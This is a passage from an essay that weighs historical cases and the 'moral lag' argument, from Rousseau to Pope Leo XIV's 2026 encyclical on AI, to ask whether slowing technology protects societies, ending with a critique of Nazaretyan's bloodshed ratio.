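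Unequal access to guns helped start this cycle in West Africa, as it did in New Zealand, but the cycle continued even when local armies were evenly matched. A Māori tribe could stop buying muskets in large numbers once it had enough. In West Africa, European traders kept paying for captives, and gunpowder that spoiled in the humid climate had to be replaced. West Africans did not manufacture guns in the 18th century, so they depended on the same traders for their defence. The transatlantic slave trade ended only after foreign governments acted against it. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, but other countries' ships continued to carry captives into the 1860s.

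The case supports restraint in selling weapons more than it supports slower invention. The Catholic Church's ban on selling guns to non-Christians had provided some restraint for a time, but Dutch and English Protestants did not recognise it and began selling guns in large numbers. The Portuguese, afraid of losing business, soon followed.

### Wages in early industrial England

England's industrial revolution was largely home-grown, so it is closer to a test of whether the speed of a society's own inventions can harm it. The main evidence is a long period in which the economy grew but wages hardly did. The economic historian Robert Allen named it "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of industrial workers in 1845.

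Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%, according to Allen's figures in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019). Allen's later *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021) describes the average real wage as flat from 1770 to 1840, with rising inequality between workers. Averages also hide the worst losses, such as those of handloom weavers, whose earnings collapsed as power looms spread.

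Allen argues in *Engels' pause* (2009) that the new methods needed a great deal of capital, so more of the gains went to the people who owned it. They invested part of their profits, and eventually there was enough capital for wages to rise as well. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker grew by 90% and real wages by 123%. If Allen is right, part of the problem was again unequal ownership, this time of property rather than weapons, and further investment ended the pause. Slowing that investment could have delayed the rise in wages, although a government could have taxed the profits or helped displaced weavers without slowing it.

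Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the idea that owners took most of the gains, finding that labour's share of national income changed little. His explanation depends on which prices one uses to adjust wages. If a weaver's wage and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth falls by a fifth, the mill owner must sell 25% more cloth to pay that wage (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), but a weaver who spends nearly everything on bread and rent is hardly better off. Output and pay can therefore appear to diverge even when owners take no larger share.

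Crafts also argues that technical progress was modest in this period, and that this held back both wages and productivity. The growth rate is consistent with his claim about the pace, since a 46% rise over 60 years is only about 0.6% a year, which would be unimpressive in a modern economy. On his account, England's workers suffered partly because technology improved too slowly. The dispute over shares is not settled, but either way this period is weak evidence that fast growth in technical power endangered a society. Many people had harsh lives, often short ones in the new industrial towns, but the English population roughly doubled and the state survived.

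### The end of the Bronze Age

Around 1200 BC, many of the richest cities in the eastern Mediterranean burned within a few decades. The Hittite empire in what is now Turkey and the palace kingdoms of Mycenaean Greece disappeared, and some lands entered a dark age of more than four hundred years. Whole societies broke down, a graver outcome than anything in industrial England. If a new technology caused this, the case for premise 1 would be very strong.

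Drews (2020), in *The End of the Bronze Age*, argues that new ways of fighting caused the collapse of the Bronze Age kingdoms. The kingdoms relied on chariots, which carried archers and were expensive to build and maintain. Bryn Mawr Classical Review (1994) cites his evidence that a Hittite king brought 3,500 chariots to the battle of Kadesh. In Drews's account, raiders on foot learned to bring down the horses with javelins and then fight at close quarters with better swords. Poorer peoples beyond the kingdoms' borders could suddenly defeat the armies that had kept them out, and they plundered the cities.

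The main problem with Drews's argument is that chariots remained in use for centuries after the collapse. According to COJS, a Jewish-history site, the Assyrian king Shalmaneser III took 2,002 chariots to Syria in 853 BC, and his opponents had 3,900. In the site's view, better cavalry probably did more than infantry to make chariots obsolete in the Near East. In Greece, chariot warfare may have vanished because the palaces that paid for it had already fallen, in which case Drews mistook a result of the collapse for its cause.

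Other explanations include drought, famine, earthquakes, internal revolt and the failure of long-distance trade. In 2023, Sturt Manning and colleagues used the rings and chemistry of ancient juniper wood to identify a severe drought in central Turkey from about 1198 to 1196 BC, around the time the Hittites abandoned their capital. The archaeologist Eric Cline thinks several disasters struck together and that each kingdom's failure weakened its trading partners. His account fits a collapse across such different lands better than a change in infantry tactics does, though the new tactics may have helped the raiders once the kingdoms were weak.

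Even if Drews is right, his account complicates the case for slowing technology. The new weapons probably came partly from outside the kingdoms, and they mattered because the kingdoms' enemies used them before the kingdoms adapted. The kingdoms might have survived if they had changed faster. Nobody can estimate how many people died. Recovery took centuries, so we can infer little from how the harm ended about what would have prevented it.

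### Qing China and the danger of falling behind

The strongest counterexample to a general case for slowness is the First Opium War, fought between Britain and China from 1839 to 1842. Britain sent a fleet after China's ruling Qing dynasty confiscated and destroyed British merchants' opium. The fleet included the *Nemesis*, an iron steamship that could tow warships up rivers and attack in shallow water. Chinese war junks and coastal forts could do little against the British force. By one common but rough estimate, around 20,000 Chinese were killed or wounded, while disease killed far more British troops than battle did. In 1842 the Qing ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

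The Chinese invented gunpowder weapons, and Qing armies still used advanced cannon in the 17th century. The historian Tonio Andrade attributes the later military gap with Europe mainly to a long period of relative peace that began around 1760, when China had few strong rivals. European states, meanwhile, fought one another repeatedly and improved their weapons. If he is right, avoiding arms races made China safer from its neighbours for several decades but then left it exposed to a distant state that had been through many.

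The harm again came from a technology that one side had and the other lacked, and that arrived from outside, but this time the slower society was the one in danger. Advising every society to slow down for its own safety would have been bad advice for the Qing. From the 1860s Qing officials built modern arsenals and bought warships, but this did not quickly repair the damage, and China lost a war to Japan in 1895. Japan, whose earlier rulers had let firearms decline, had industrialised rapidly after 1868. This protected it from China's fate but also helped it become an aggressor.

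The Qing had not chosen to slow the development of weapons, so their defeat shows the danger of being slow for any reason, not the result of a deliberate policy. Money, training and political divisions also contributed. The defeat weakens the argument for slowing alone, but it leaves the argument for rivals agreeing to slow down together largely intact, because Britain would have found the war harder to win if it had also had only sailing ships and older guns. From China's side, the war is another example of a society harmed by rapid technical change, since Britain's progress made China vulnerable.

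### Toynbee, Kemp and Seshat

The British historian Arnold Toynbee looked for a pattern across the whole of history by comparing about twenty civilisations in *A Study of History*, published in twelve volumes between 1934 and 1961. He thought militarism was the most common cause of their breakdown, because societies that became good at war turned their armies on their neighbours and then on themselves, until the fighting exhausted them. His favourite example was Assyria, which kept improving its army for centuries and was destroyed soon after the height of its power.

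Toynbee also held that technology could improve while a society declined, and he regarded improvements in military technique as a usual symptom of decline. This supports the case for slowing technology less than it seems to, because worse weapons would not have saved a society already in decline.

Professional historians harshly criticised Toynbee's method. The Dutch historian Pieter Geyl, who debated him on BBC radio in 1948, accused him of choosing examples that suited his pattern and then presenting the pattern as a discovery. Toynbee's dates illustrate the problem. He placed the breakdown of Greek civilisation in 431 BC, at the start of the Peloponnesian War, and treated Rome as part of the same civilisation. Because that date is so early, the pattern is almost guaranteed, and Archimedes' machines and Rome's roads and aqueducts all count as technical improvements during a decline.

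*Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) draws on a much larger collection of cases, a database of more than 440 societal lifespans over 5,000 years. Kemp uses the name "Goliaths" for large hierarchies that rule by force. He argues that weapons helped them arise, because a small group that could monopolise good weapons, such as bronze swords, could dominate everyone else. He also worries about modern powers competing to build dangerous technologies. But rapid technical change is not among the causes of past collapse that Ikenberry (2026) draws from the book in his review: territorial overreach, inequality, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership.

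Kemp finds that the average state lasted 326 years and the largest ones only 155, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Goliath's Curse* (2025). If the risk of ending was constant, the average state had about a 0.3% chance of ending each year, and the largest about 0.6%. But the end of a state may not be a disaster for its people. Kemp thinks Somalia was better off without its dictatorship, for example. He is also aware that the historical record omits almost everyone who lived in these millennia, according to Peace Magazine's *Goliath’s Curse* (2026). The data are therefore better evidence of how long governments lasted than of whether ordinary people were in danger.

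*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) studied military technology from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution using the Seshat databank, which records what scholars know about past societies in a common format. The best predictors of change were world population, the connections between regions, and earlier advances such as ironworking and horse riding. A state's size and the sophistication of its government played no major role. This suggests that any one state had little control over the general pace, because new weapons tended to arrive through its contacts with others.

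A 2022 study by Turchin and other Seshat researchers examined the influence in the other direction and found that military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry, was one of the strongest drivers of the growth of large and complex states, along with more productive farming. Toynbee could have accepted that better weapons went with growth without changing his theory, because he thought that huge empires were themselves a late stage of decline. This shows how hard the theory is to test. Growth is also an incomplete measure of success, because states often grew by conquering other societies and destroying or absorbing them.

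Neither Kemp's averages nor Seshat's data shows on its own that new weapons produce large states, which then collapse sooner. Kemp's averages don't separate the effect of weapons from that of size, and Seshat's measure of complexity doesn't indicate how long a state will last.

### From cases to a general law

A historical law would have to specify how often rapid change leads to disaster, or at least when it does. Akop Nazaretyan proposed an ambitious law of this kind, the techno-humanitarian balance, in which a society's survival depends on its restraint keeping up with its technology. A handful of disasters can't establish such a law, because choosing cases that went badly creates a selection effect, just as studying only disputes does. A list of harmed societies would leave out smallpox vaccination, which reached several continents within a decade of Edward Jenner publishing his work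 on it in 1798 and saved a great many lives.

A single case can still refute a universal claim. The Musket Wars disprove the idea that new weapons always deter, and the Qing defeat disproves the idea that slower societies are always safer. Detailed cases can also reveal how harm occurs, which an average over hundreds of states would hide. Whatley, for example, could trace the steps of the cycle of guns and slaves year by year.

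A better test would choose episodes of rapid change before looking at how they ended, and compare them with similar societies where change was slower. Seshat's method of sampling regions around the world partly does this, but a researcher would still have to measure speed separately from power and unequal possession. That is difficult because a technology that spreads quickly almost always reaches some people first. Each Māori tribe's decision to buy muskets also changed the danger to the others, and the same was true of West African states, so counting every tribe or state as a separate case would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

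## The claim that spiritual growth must match technical power

Weapons and mills have done harm, but blaming that harm on people's moral immaturity is a further claim. Writers have made it since at least the 18th century, often in a sentence or two about power growing faster than wisdom. They used similar language but disagreed about the problem. Some thought people lacked inner or spiritual growth. Others thought people lacked the judgement to use their power well, or that their laws and institutions were out of date. Each problem calls for a different remedy, and hardly any of these writers wanted research to stop.

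### Rousseau

In 1749 the Academy of Dijon offered a prize for an essay on whether the revival of the sciences and arts had improved morals. Jean-Jacques Rousseau won it by answering no. In his *Discourse on the Sciences and Arts*, he argued that people's souls had grown more corrupt as their learning advanced, as regularly as the tides follow the moon. He thought learning grew out of idleness and vanity and then encouraged both. A society that rewarded talent, he argued, stopped rewarding virtue and ended up with plenty of physicists and poets but no citizens. His evidence was a list of learned peoples whom rougher ones had conquered, including the Egyptians, the Greeks and the Chinese. Rousseau chose examples that fit his argument, as critics later said Toynbee did, and military defeat is poor evidence of moral decline.

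Rousseau's claim is stronger than the moral lag theory, which holds that morals improve too slowly. He thought progress was making them worse. If he was right, slowing science would do good directly by weakening the cause of the harm, whereas on the lag theory it would only give morals more time to improve. Yet Rousseau did not recommend slowing science. He told his critics that destroying the libraries and academies would return Europe to barbarism without improving its morals, because a people that had lost its innocence never recovered it.

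### A ten-year holiday for science

The Bishop of Ripon, E. A. Burroughs, proposed a halt to scientific research, although he may not have meant it. On Sunday 4 September 1927 he preached at Leeds parish church to members of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which was holding its annual meeting in the city. The Association's president, the anatomist Sir Arthur Keith, had just given an address defending Darwin, and some newspapers hoped for a quarrel about evolution. Burroughs instead argued that science was too successful and was changing society faster than people could change themselves, as Collins (1978) summarises the sermon in *The British Association for the Advancement of Science and Public Attitudes*.

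*Bishop's Hint to Scientists* (1927), a newspaper report, describes the bishop asking whether people had lost their sense of direction amid so many discoveries, and whether they dared go on "enlarging man's body without some hope of saving his soul". He thought they could live very happily if aviation, wireless and television advanced no further. He suggested, "at the risk of being lynched", that human happiness outside scientific circles would not necessarily fall if every physics and chemistry laboratory closed for ten years. The scientists would put their patience and resourcefulness into "recovering the lost art of getting on together". According to The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927), he exempted physiological research, which would have allowed much of medicine to continue.

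The plan therefore had two parts, a pause in research and a transfer of effort, and the press mostly ignored the transfer. But the pause would have achieved little without it. If, for illustration, technical power doubled every ten years and moral capacity every hundred, moral capacity would grow by about 7% during a ten-year pause (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07). Once research resumed, the gap would return to its earlier size in a little over a year. If the problem is a difference in speed, a pause helps for long only if people also learn to grow morally faster. Burroughs did not explain how chemists would bring that about. He also told the congregation that ultimately only a personal God could save man, which makes the chemists' role harder to see.

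According to the Sun (Auckland) in *No Rest* (1927), Keith called the sermon a "bitter attack" on his address and the proposal typical of a Church that "does not realise that we cannot rest. Nothing can rest." But The Spectator found nothing about Darwinism in the sermon, so Keith seems to have responded to what he expected the bishop to say. Time's *At Leeds* reported that the physicist Sir Oliver Lodge said the bishop reminded him of his grandmother, who was alarmed by trains going at 40 miles an hour. Time also quoted the New York Times as saying that the bishop "can hardly have been serious", a remark that Collins attributes to The Times of London.

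The Spectator was kinder, calling the suggestion "not very practical" but the idea behind it "highly respectable", because people were putting much more effort into research than into the more important problem of remaking man. This was closer to what Burroughs wanted. He told the Evening Standard afterwards that people could not get on without "a change of mind in man".

In a 1930 letter, he assured the American physicist Robert Millikan that he had made the remark "with a broad smile". Scientists nevertheless spent a long time rebutting it. Collins found repeated references to the ten-year holiday in the British Association's proceedings up to the Second World War, and says it became almost obligatory for the association's president to spend part of his address defending science. The historian Carroll Pursell, whom Collins quotes, suspected that the scientists had either greatly overestimated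 support for a halt or seen some advantage in "beating a dead horse".

The physicist Sir William Bragg, the next president, gave his answer in Glasgow in September 1928. According to *Science Must Go On* (1928), he said that a ten-year holiday would be impossible because nobody could prevent interested men from making inquiries. No one knew what research would find, and the leading researchers would continue without thinking about it. He also argued that a halt would be undesirable because modern craftsmanship, "with all its noise and ugliness", was feeding and clothing millions who would otherwise die.

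Bragg's argument that a halt was impossible is convincing when applied to curiosity, but much less convincing when applied to the laboratories Burroughs had proposed closing. Physicists and chemists needed equipment and salaries, and in the same address Bragg described a new class of researchers who worked for firms and trade associations. A government could have stopped much of that work by taxing or forbidding it. But Britain could not have closed the laboratories of Germany or the United States, which was a better reason to doubt the plan than the one Bragg gave.

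Later events partly support the bishop. Physicists discovered the neutron in 1932 and nuclear fission at the end of 1938. If every laboratory in the world had closed from 1927 to 1937, and all subsequent work had been delayed by ten years, fission would have been discovered around 1948, three years after the end of the war in which the United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities. But the closure would also have delayed radar and the first sulfa drugs, which came from the laboratories of a German chemical company. People also did not grow noticeably wiser in those ten years. Hitler came to power, Japan invaded China, and governments showed less restraint in 1937 than in 1927. The decade doesn't test the full plan, because nobody redirected the scientists' energy, but it suggests that time alone would not have been enough.

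Millikan (1930) conceded that the bishop's views were "not so uncommon" and that scientists were partly responsible for them. He quoted Raymond Fosdick, an American lawyer who had warned in *The Old Savage in the New Civilization* that humanity was in "unique peril". In another defence of science, covered in the press report *Science Will Save Mankind*, Millikan replied that every scientific advance has ten times as many peaceful uses as destructive ones. However, one destructive use can do more harm than ten peaceful ones do good.

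American religious writers and other humanists revived the proposal in the early years of the Depression, when many Americans were asking whether machines destroyed more jobs than they created (Kevles, 1978, *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's*). People still remembered it in 1946, after its author had died, though not very accurately. In a letter to the editor titled *Values in Education*, Mozley (1946) corrected an article that had credited the idea to the Bishop of Bradford.

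### Ewing's address and the replies

In 1932, when nearly three million people in Britain were out of work, Sir Alfred Ewing, a 77-year-old engineer and president of the British Association, gave the same diagnosis as the bishop. He told the association's meeting in York that he now watched the "sweeping pageant of discovery and invention" with some disillusion. Engineers had given people great benefits, he said, but man was "ethically unprepared for so great a bounty" and had gained command of nature before learning to command himself. *Nature* printed his address with its own leading article, *The Contribution of Science to the Future* (1932).

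He had two failures of self-command in mind, one between nations and the other in work. Geologists had told him of extinct species that perished because their equipment for attack and defence was so large and efficient, and he thought this held a lesson for the governments then discussing disarmament in Geneva. He believed states would have to give up some sovereignty if civilisation was to survive. In work, mass production had taken away the satisfaction of craftsmanship and left many people without jobs. A new Ford factory in Essex would soon produce two cars a minute. Even if society shared out the work and the goods fairly, he doubted that people were ready to use their new leisure well.

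Ewing proposed an institutional remedy for nations but had none for mechanised work. He said "I cannot tell" and hoped for spiritual betterment. He didn't propose slowing down. He thought it impossible to go back, but that is not an argument against a pause, which would only keep things as they were. According to Collins, the Sheriff of York and other local people then asked Ewing for a public statement to guide action. He consulted his colleagues and decided he could not produce anything suitable.

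Ewing did make one confident judgement, that electrical communication was an unqualified blessing that "even the folly of nations cannot pervert". Within a year Germany's new government was using radio for propaganda. Anyone who hopes to delay only the dangerous technologies has to predict which ones they are, and Ewing, an expert in the field, got an important one wrong.

Others accepted Ewing's facts but thought something else was lagging. *The Contribution of Science to the Future* blamed mistakes in economics and politics rather than machinery. It argued that factories were modern but finance and distribution were still pre-scientific, and proposed applying scientific method to them too, with a moral purpose that science could not supply. *York and Ottawa* (1932), a socialist reply, quoted Ewing's lines about self-command and then blamed private ownership. At the York meeting, the engineer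 Miles Walker proposed a self-supporting colony of about 100,000 people, directed by engineers, scientists and economists, which would gradually expand to cover the world. According to Collins, The Times called this "scientific Fascism".

The following year's president, the biochemist Sir Frederick Gowland Hopkins, said that machines should go on replacing human labour. The Post's *Not Pessimistic* (1933) reports that he wanted the country to plan for the results and suggested a new "House" of its best intellects, free of party politics, to discuss problems well before they became urgent. Within about a year, people looking at the same factories and unemployment had proposed scientific economics, socialism, rule by engineers and an advisory chamber, but none of them had proposed slower invention.

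Ogburn had stated the institutional diagnosis in general terms a decade earlier, in *Social Change* (1922). He called the lagging part "adaptive culture", meaning the customs, beliefs and laws that people use to manage their tools and factories. He thought that people's inherited nature changed far too slowly to explain modern social change, so he looked for the cause of the lag in culture. Such a lag can end without anyone becoming a better person. American states could pass workers' compensation laws without employers first becoming more compassionate, although more compassion would probably have helped.

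### A larger soul

The French philosopher Henri Bergson would not have thought new laws enough, because he believed that humanity's soul had to grow along with its technical power. In *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion*, published in the same year as Ewing's address, he described tools as extensions of the human body. He argued that engines burning coal and oil had made that body enormous, while the soul had not grown and was now too small to fill it and too weak to direct it. "The body, now larger," he wrote, "calls for a bigger soul." Burroughs had used almost the same image in his sermon.

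When Bergson called for a bigger soul, he meant a move from "closed" to "open" morality. He thought most people have a closed morality, which binds them to their own group and prepares them to fight outsiders, and that machines make those fights deadlier. An open morality extends love to everyone. He thought the great mystics had reached it and that others could acquire it from their example. He also recommended a simpler life and complained that industry produced luxuries for some before it fed everyone. Yet he did not want machinery to stop advancing, because people who have to struggle for food have little time for the spirit. He thought machinery, in turn, needed mysticism to give it a purpose. On this view, slowing all technology would hold back spiritual growth as well as machinery.

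The Indian philosopher and spiritual teacher Sri Aurobindo made the most extreme version of the claim. In *The Life Divine*, which he revised for publication as a book in 1939 and 1940, he wrote that man had created a civilisation "too big for his limited mental capacity and understanding", and for his moral and spiritual capacity, which was even more limited. He thought better schools and governments could not solve the problem because they were products of the same limited mind. Human beings had to evolve a higher consciousness, which he called supramental, through spiritual practice begun by a few people and then taken up by others. Nobody has shown that such a consciousness is possible. If Aurobindo was right that only this would solve the problem, delaying technology by ten or even fifty years would hardly matter.

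Martin Luther King used similar language for a much more practical purpose. In his Nobel lecture in Oslo on 11 December 1964, he said that people had learned to fly like birds and swim like fish but not to live together as brothers. "Enlarged material powers spell enlarged peril", he warned, unless the soul grew in proportion. He named racial injustice, poverty and war as three forms of this failure. In response, he called for nonviolent action, help for the poor and international agreements that would turn the arms race into a "peace race". He thought the world already had the resources and techniques to end poverty and lacked only the will, so he wanted people to use technology more for that purpose.

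King's movement is some evidence that moral change need not take centuries. The Civil Rights Act became law in July 1964, less than nine years after the Montgomery bus boycott began, a shorter time than the bishop's proposed holiday. The Act did not depend on every segregationist having a change of heart. King often said that a law could not make a man love him but could keep the man from lynching him. Inner growth among some people helped produce an institution that restrained the rest, which suggests that the two kinds of lag are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

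### Anders and the failure of imagination

The German philosopher Günther Anders thought even good people could be unprepared for modern technology. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he described a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. A person can mourn one victim and perhaps picture ten, but can help kill a hundred thousand without being able to feel what that means. He observed that modern people have the opposite problem from utopians, who cannot make what they imagine.

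Anders's diagnosis differs from Bergson's because it doesn't assume a lack of love. A kind and conscientious technician might help to destroy a city because each task is small and the result is beyond anything he can picture. Anders corresponded with such a man, Claude Eatherly, who had flown the weather plane ahead of the Hiroshima bomber and later suffered from guilt. Anders wanted people to practise stretching their imagination and to refuse work whose effects they could not bear to picture. If enough people refused, they would slow a technology, but Anders was arguing against nuclear weapons, not invention in general. Hans Jonas later based an ethics of responsibility on a related worry about distant effects.

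### Catholic teaching from Paul VI to Francis

Popes have repeated the claim for more than half a century, but what they ask for has changed. Pope Paul VI gave the standard version in a 1970 address to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. He said that the most extraordinary scientific, technical and economic advances "will in the long run go against man" unless accompanied by "authentic moral and social progress". People had learned to control nature, he said, and now had to control how they used that power. John Paul II wrote in 1979 that technology demanded a proportional development of ethics, which unfortunately always seemed to be left behind. Neither pope proposed slower research as the remedy.

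In *Spe Salvi*, a 2007 encyclical (a papal letter setting out teaching for the whole Church), Benedict XVI wrote that technical progress without matching ethical formation and inner growth was a threat rather than progress. He explained the lag by arguing that moral decisions do not accumulate in the same way as scientific knowledge, which lets each generation begin where the last one stopped. Every person is free and has to choose again, and can either learn from the moral experience of their ancestors or reject it. He thought good institutions help but can never guarantee good conduct.

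If Benedict was right, more time would not let inner restraint catch up with technology. After a century's delay, new people would face the same choice, possibly with better laws but without a century's extra virtue. His argument may be too strong. Most people now reject slavery without having to work out for themselves why it is wrong, which looks like moral learning passed from one generation to the next, although he was right that people could unlearn it.

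Pope Francis added the question of speed to this teaching in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. He wrote that nobody was suggesting a return to the Stone Age, but that people needed to slow down and look at reality in a different way. Slower production and consumption, he thought, could at times lead to another form of progress. He was writing mainly about consumption and damage to nature, and was not proposing to halt research. He also borrowed an explanation from the theologian Romano Guardini, who had written that modern man "has not been trained to use power well". This explanation is more hopeful than Benedict's, because people can design and improve training.

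### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV applied this teaching to AI in his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Four paragraphs bear most directly on the pace of development, and in each he asks for less than the best-known words suggest. Some phrases in the encyclical can be read as a demand for a halt, both by readers who wanted one and by those who feared it.

In paragraph 106, Leo writes that people can ask for caution, careful testing and "at times, a slower pace in adopting AI" without being against progress. He is defending people who ask for a slower pace more than prescribing one himself. The slower pace is also in adoption, so a hospital could postpone using an AI system to rank patients until independent experts had tested it, even if the developer kept working on the next version. Leo's reason is that technology often grows faster than "awareness, norms, safeguards and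 institutions". A society can write down or set up all of these except awareness, so he is mostly claiming that institutions lag behind technology. His remedies fit that claim: strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who do their job.

In paragraph 107, Leo argues that "alignment", the developers' term for making AI systems act in accordance with human values, is not enough if a few people choose those values. He wants politics to be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities can still take part and ask questions. This could apply more widely than paragraph 106, because it isn't limited to adoption. But he asks only for the ability to slow down, and doesn't say when to use it. His reason is as much democratic as protective, so even a harmless system might have to wait if the people living under its rules had had no say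 in them.

The call to "disarm" AI in paragraph 110 sounds like the most radical of the four. Leo means freeing AI from the mentality of armed competition. He sees that mentality in business as well as in military affairs, in a "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets". He also wants to free AI from monopolies and open it to debate. He says that disarming does not mean rejecting technology, and he proposes no treaty or limit on computing power in the paragraph. If companies gave up racing, they would probably develop AI more slowly. But breaking up monopolies could speed up development, and in the previous paragraph Leo asks for universal access to these technologies, which might spread them faster.

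In paragraph 117, Leo discusses transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, and returns to Paul VI's warning that scientific advances without moral and social progress turn against humanity. He writes that the key issue is the vision behind a technology, not its use as such. He fears that if people come to see human beings as something to perfect or surpass, they will more easily accept that some lives are worth less and that the vulnerable should bear the sacrifices. Slowing technology would not correct a false idea of human worth, which someone could apply just as thoroughly in twenty years as in five.

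Leo therefore does not call for a general halt to AI, and the four paragraphs set no date or length for a slowdown. Burroughs wanted scientists to stop work for ten years, whereas Leo sees an urgent need for deeper research, alongside moral and spiritual discernment, because developers themselves have only a limited understanding of how their systems work.

Leo is also more confident than Benedict that moral progress can last. He cites the founding of the Red Cross committee in 1863, the abolition of slavery, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and the Refugee Convention of 1951. He writes that abolition changed consciences as well as laws. But these achievements took a long time, and Leo says that moral progress nearly always does. He says that any statement about AI may quickly become outdated. If safeguards take decades and the systems change within months, a slower pace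 "at times" might fall well short of what his own diagnosis requires. He leaves it to others to decide when those times are, so governments could quote him to support delaying almost everything or almost nothing.

### Three diagnoses and their remedies

Several of these writers gave more than one diagnosis, so the table lists each writer under the one that mattered most to the argument discussed.

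| What lags | Who held it | Remedy | Use of extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner or spiritual growth | Burroughs, Bergson, Aurobindo, King, Benedict XVI | Conversion, spiritual practice, nonviolence | Uncertain, since growth may not come with time |
| Ethical judgement | Ewing (on leisure), Anders, Guardini, Leo XIV (paragraph 117) | Moral education, exercise of the imagination, refusal of harmful work | Training people and thinking through the effects |
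| Institutions | Ogburn, *Nature* in 1932, Hopkins, Leo XIV (paragraph 106) | Laws, independent oversight, planning | Passing laws and building up inspection |

Suppose a bank starts using a computer system that wrongly refuses loans to people from poor districts. If the managers know this and don't care, the fault is in their character. If they are decent people who never thought about the families being refused, they need better judgement. If they do care but no rule lets applicants see the reasons or appeal, the bank needs such a rule. Introducing the system more slowly would spare some applicants in all three cases. The delay alone would not make indifferent managers care, but a legislature could use it to create a right of appeal.

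People who hold the inner version but doubt that preaching will work may look for other means. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, for example, have proposed research into biomedical ways to improve people's moral dispositions. That would require faster progress in at least one science, which is far from what Burroughs had in mind.

The diagnosis also affects how a pause could end. A government that stops a technology until inspectors are ready can say how many it needs and check whether it has them. If it stops the technology until people are good enough, it has no agreed way to tell when they are, and someone could always judge that they need another ten years. On the inner version, a pause could therefore easily become a ban.

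## Whether restraint has lagged behind power

The bishops, engineers and philosophers who said that restraint had fallen behind power did not try to measure either. Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian psychologist and anthropologist, looked for numbers that might test the techno-humanitarian balance, his proposed law that a society survives only if its restraint keeps up with its technology. *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes* (Nazaretyan, 2009) gives an equation for the law and figures on violent deaths.

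### Nazaretyan's equation

The zoologist Konrad Lorenz thought that species with dangerous natural weapons also had strong instincts against killing their own kind. Humans descended from weakly armed apes, so on this view they lacked such an instinct when they began to make stone weapons. Nazaretyan suggests that most early toolmaking groups destroyed themselves, and that the survivors were those in which a neurotic fear of the vengeful dead discouraged killing. On his account, culture has had to supply the missing restraint ever since. He also reports that lions kill each other more often than humans do, relative to their numbers. He takes this as evidence that culture works well, but it also casts some doubt on Lorenz's premise, since lions are well armed and should have the instinct.

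He writes the balance as an equation:

internal stability = f₁(R) / f₂(T)

R is the quality of a society's cultural restraint, T is its technological potential, and the functions f₁ and f₂ turn them into numbers. Internal stability is the ability to avoid disasters of the society's own making. External stability, the ability to withstand droughts or invaders, rises with T. New technology therefore makes a society safer from outside threats but more exposed to the mistakes of its own leaders and crowds. His example of restraint far ahead of technology is Confucian China, which he considers stable to the point of stagnation. The Opium War fits his claim about external stability, because China's older weapons could not keep the British out.

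Nazaretyan wrote that the functions in the equation and the methods of measurement were still "under consideration", so the equation can't be used to determine whether a society is safe when restraint and technology grow at the same rate. For example, when R and T both double, stability stays the same if the two functions are simply R and T, but halves if f₂ is T² instead.

Nazaretyan's R is also a strange mixture of the complexity of a society's organisation, the amount of information in its culture and the complexity of its members' thinking. By those measures, Germany in 1939 would probably have scored well. His shorter summary in *Technology and Psychology* includes law and order alongside values and norms, so a low R could mean moral lag, institutional lag or both. *The Techno-Humanitarian Balance and Modernity* (2020) disputes a deeper assumption, that people and technology are different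 in nature. It compares a model built on his hypothesis with one built on Bostrom's ideas, which treat technology as part of human nature, and favours the second.

A worse problem is that nobody has scored R and T independently of what happened next. A historian can say that a powerful society that collapsed had too little restraint and that one that survived had enough, so no society could be evidence against the law. As with the historical cases, a proper test would have to rate societies without looking at how they ended.

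Nazaretyan comes closest to this when he describes the mood before a crisis. People feel all-powerful, believe that resources are inexhaustible and look forward to "small victorious wars". He points to photographs of happy crowds in European capitals in August 1914. A researcher could look for such a mood without knowing the outcome, but would also have to count the confident societies that came to no harm, such as Victorian Britain, which cheered many small wars and ended the century richer.

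His most vivid example is a "Mountain Khmer" tribe that acquired American carbines during the Vietnam War. In his account, the hunters wiped out the local animals and then shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains and disappeared. His source is a 1994 Russian article about society and nature, and he gives neither the tribe's name nor the number of deaths. He calls the tribe Palaeolithic, although Cambodia's highland peoples had long farmed and used iron. They also lived in a war zone, where bombing could scatter a village even if its people showed restraint. Māori tribes also acquired guns quickly, going from clubs to muskets within a generation, but after terrible losses they made truces and survived.

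### Checking the bloodshed ratio

Nazaretyan did derive a consequence that numbers could contradict. If restraint had not improved, people should have killed a growing share of one another as weapons became deadlier and populations denser. He therefore defined a bloodshed ratio for each century:

bloodshed ratio = (war deaths + deaths from repression + everyday killings) / (population at the start + in the middle + at the end)

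He adds three populations to approximate three successive generations. For the 20th century, these are about 1.6, 2.5 and 6.1 billion people, which total roughly the 10.1 billion he uses. He estimates that the century's wars killed 100 to 120 million people, including indirect deaths. That is 1.0 to 1.2% of the total, so his figure of about 1% follows from his own numbers.

His comparison with the 19th century is less reliable and can't show whether the share of people killed by war rose or fell. He divides about 35 million war deaths by 3 billion people, which gives 1.2%. But his own method gives about 3.9 billion people (1.0 + 1.3 + 1.6), and a share of 0.9%. On that basis, war killed a slightly larger share of people in the 20th century than in the 19th. The 35 million may also be too low, because historians often attribute 20 million deaths or more to China's Taiping Rebellion alone.

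The method also makes earlier centuries look bloodier than they were. A population that stays at size *p* and has 40 births a year for every 1,000 people has 4*p* births over a century, so 5*p* people live through at least part of it. The formula counts only 3*p*, which overstates the share killed by two thirds. The error is much smaller for the 20th century, when perhaps 11 or 12 billion people were alive at some point.

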